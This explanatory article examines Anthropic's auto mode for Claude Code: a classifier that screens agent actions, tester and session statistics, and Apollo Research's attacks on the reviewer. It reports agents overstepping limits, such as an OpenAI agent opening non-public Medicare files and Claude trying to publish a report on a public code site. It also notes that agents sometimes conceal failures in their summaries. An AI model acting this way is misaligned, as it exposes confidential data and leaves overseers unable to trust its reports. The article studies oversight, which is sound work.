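In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so Claude no longer asks users for routine approval. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user.

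The company's case is that an automated check should be compared with what people really do when a prompt appears. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. The published totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
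| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where auto mode failed.

These figures don't show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053. The closest evidence comes from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, which saw at least one block in about 10% of sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes.

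Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because it covers only flagged sessions. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include 63 harmful ones per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 auto-mode sessions. The comparison is also limited because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

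An automated reviewer also needs correcting, but users see no prompt when it allows a harmful action, so their feedback is one-sided. Anthropic therefore had outside specialists at Apollo Research, an AI safety company, look for the reviewer's mistakes. Apollo devised synthetic attacks and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, Apollo tested it again on both the shared attacks and attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In this kind of testing, people correct the reviewer itself instead of judging single commands, so one correction can affect many users. But specialists find only the failures they think to look for, so a random audit of allowed actions would still be needed to estimate how often the reviewer misses harmful ones in ordinary use.

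Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. By Bainbridge's reasoning, this is a bad time to hand control back to the user, who may not have followed the session for hours.

The experiment gives good reason not to rely on frequent prompts for routine commands. It doesn't test the oversight that Mitchell and colleagues propose, in which people get fewer requests and more support in answering them. It also doesn't justify automated review of loans or mammograms, where a second program might miss the same cases as the first. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

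### When feedback comes too late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, so it could not correct the agent's behaviour for about two months. The Australian government could not respond until it heard about the incident in September.

A correction can prevent an AI system from repeating an error, but the longer the correction takes, the more often the error occurs. If an inspection camera misses 20 defective brackets a day, 1,200 will have passed inspection after 60 days. The factory can recall those brackets, at some expense. After an AI agent has opened confidential files, however, its developer can cut off its access and delete any copies but can't undo the disclosure.

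Reporting rules mostly shorten the delay after a deployer discovers an incident. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to inform the provider and the authorities immediately, but only once they have identified a serious incident. To discover incidents sooner, deployers need to check agents' actions soon after they happen. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, because agents sometimes conceal failures. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep such logs for at least six months, so a deployer that keeps them only that long could lose the evidence of a June incident by the end of December.

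Actions that nobody can undo have to be checked before they happen. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. If it hadn't, a thumbs-down afterward would have been too late to keep the report private. Anthropic has since put sending code or secrets to outside parties in a category that auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve, so users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.
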